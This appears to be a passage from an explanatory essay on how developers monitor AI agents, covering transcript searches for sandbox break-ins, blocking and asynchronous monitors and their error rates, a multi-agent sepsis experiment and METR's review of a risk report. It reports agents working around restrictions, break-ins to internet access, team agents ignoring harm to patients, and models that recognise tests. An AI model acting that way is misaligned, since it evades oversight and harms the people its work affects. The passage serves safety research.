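Finding rare incidents also requires searches on this scale. After finding three of the four break-ins in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic realised that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

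The first stage, a program that looks for addresses, made the search possible because it runs far faster than a language model can read. The search's detection rate is based on only four known cases, all of which it found. A method that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, by the calculation used earlier for detectors that catch every test failure. The four cases also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The result is good evidence that this kind of incident is rare, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

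### What developers run today

Developers use two kinds of monitor. An *asynchronous* monitor checks the record after the system has acted, which allows a longer review but cannot prevent the first harm. A *blocking* monitor checks each action before it runs. The appendix on monitoring in Anthropic's risk report covers asynchronous monitoring, through automated review of stored records, and blocking, through restricted computing environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action.

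*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an asynchronous system in which one of OpenAI's most capable models reads the sessions of coding agents used by the company's staff, including the agents' reasoning. The model grades anything suspicious within about 30 minutes of the end of a session, which is soon enough to undo a bad code change but too late to stop an agent from publishing a password. In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. A common finding was that an agent had worked around a restriction to finish what the user had asked for.

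Anthropic described a blocking monitor in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Its coding agent used to ask the user before each risky action, and users approved 93 per cent of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In the new mode, a separate model approves or blocks the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first check stops any doubtful action, and a slower second check reasons about the stopped actions.

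| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The realistic comparison is with a tired user who approves nearly every request, although a careful person who read them all would do better than the check.

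A blocking monitor also has to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, drawing on the August risk report, that classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A count of alarms would not have revealed this.

### Agents in teams

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. Srinivasan and colleagues found that when they do, the agents often notice fewer problems and do less about them.

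In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 at $500 each comes to $1,445 per patient. Meeting both goals was therefore impossible, and the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. A second task was to build a news recommender that had to stay within a limit on misinformation and reach a target for page views.

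| Model | Team's safety score compared with one agent: sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, so a 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted either result.

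The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record three behaviours: whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had discovered that it harmed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap was 18.4 points when the researchers compared runs that matched on testing, 16.8 when the runs also matched on discovery, and 3.9 when they also matched on attempts to fix the problem. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap.

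Nearly two thirds of that reduction came from the last step. Agents that had seen the harm often explained it away, left it to a colleague or ignored it, so failing to detect it was only part of the problem. The exact split depends on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours. The annotating model also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

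Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 31.8 points over an ordinary team. The experiments covered only Claude models, but the result fits the engineering view of system boundaries: when eight agents each check their own module, the outer boundary goes unmonitored unless someone is assigned to check it.

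### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its risk report covering the period to 15 July 2026, Anthropic uses evidence of this kind to estimate the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rates the risk as low, up from very low in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that serious unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

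METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

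The doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement about the rating, because the value of a low rating depends on how likely the assessment would be to return it if the risk were high. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment returns "low" in 95 per cent of cases when the risk is low. If it would also return "low" in 60 per cent of cases when the risk is high, a low rating reduces the chance of high risk only from 10 to about 7 per cent. If it would do so in just 10 per cent of those cases, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

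Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument and did not test its monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The company's report acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A rating that depends on limited capabilities will need revising as the models improve, even if the monitors perform well.

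### Systems that can tell they are being observed

A language model can sometimes recognise a test, and if it then behaves differently, the test is poor evidence of how it behaves in use. A faulty sensor, by contrast, gives the same reading whether or not a technician is watching. People disagree about how far this difference undermines methods that engineers developed for accidental faults.

According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic holds that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's assessments. Anthropic also argues that a model could not do catastrophic harm without reasoning about it at length, and that monitors would probably catch this reasoning at least once. A monitor with an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting it on each of 30 occasions would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But a monitor that cannot recognise this type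 of reasoning would miss it every time.

Thezvi doubts both arguments, arguing that a model's awareness of being tested would distort an assessment most when the model is dangerous. Thezvi also questions whether the early signs of serious misalignment would look different from the minor misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate. Anthropic did not notice that its test runs were connected to the internet until it reviewed its records, so thezvi doubts that it would notice something subtler.

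That last example also supports using ordinary methods. The break-ins were in the logs, and a search for public addresses would have revealed them at any time. The sepsis teams likewise were cooperative agents with no conflicting goals. Much of the unintended behaviour that developers have documented is careless or overeager in this way, and monitors designed for accidental faults can catch it if somebody runs them.

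Whether a detection method carries over to general-purpose models and agents depends on what it assumes. If an agent cannot alter the log of its tool calls, the log is equally good evidence whether or not the agent knows about it. A miss rate measured on test failures holds only if those failures are a fair sample of the real ones. Engineers can improve the sample for accidental faults by testing in more conditions. But if a system may recognise the test, more tests of the same kind would make the miss rate more precise without making it more representative.
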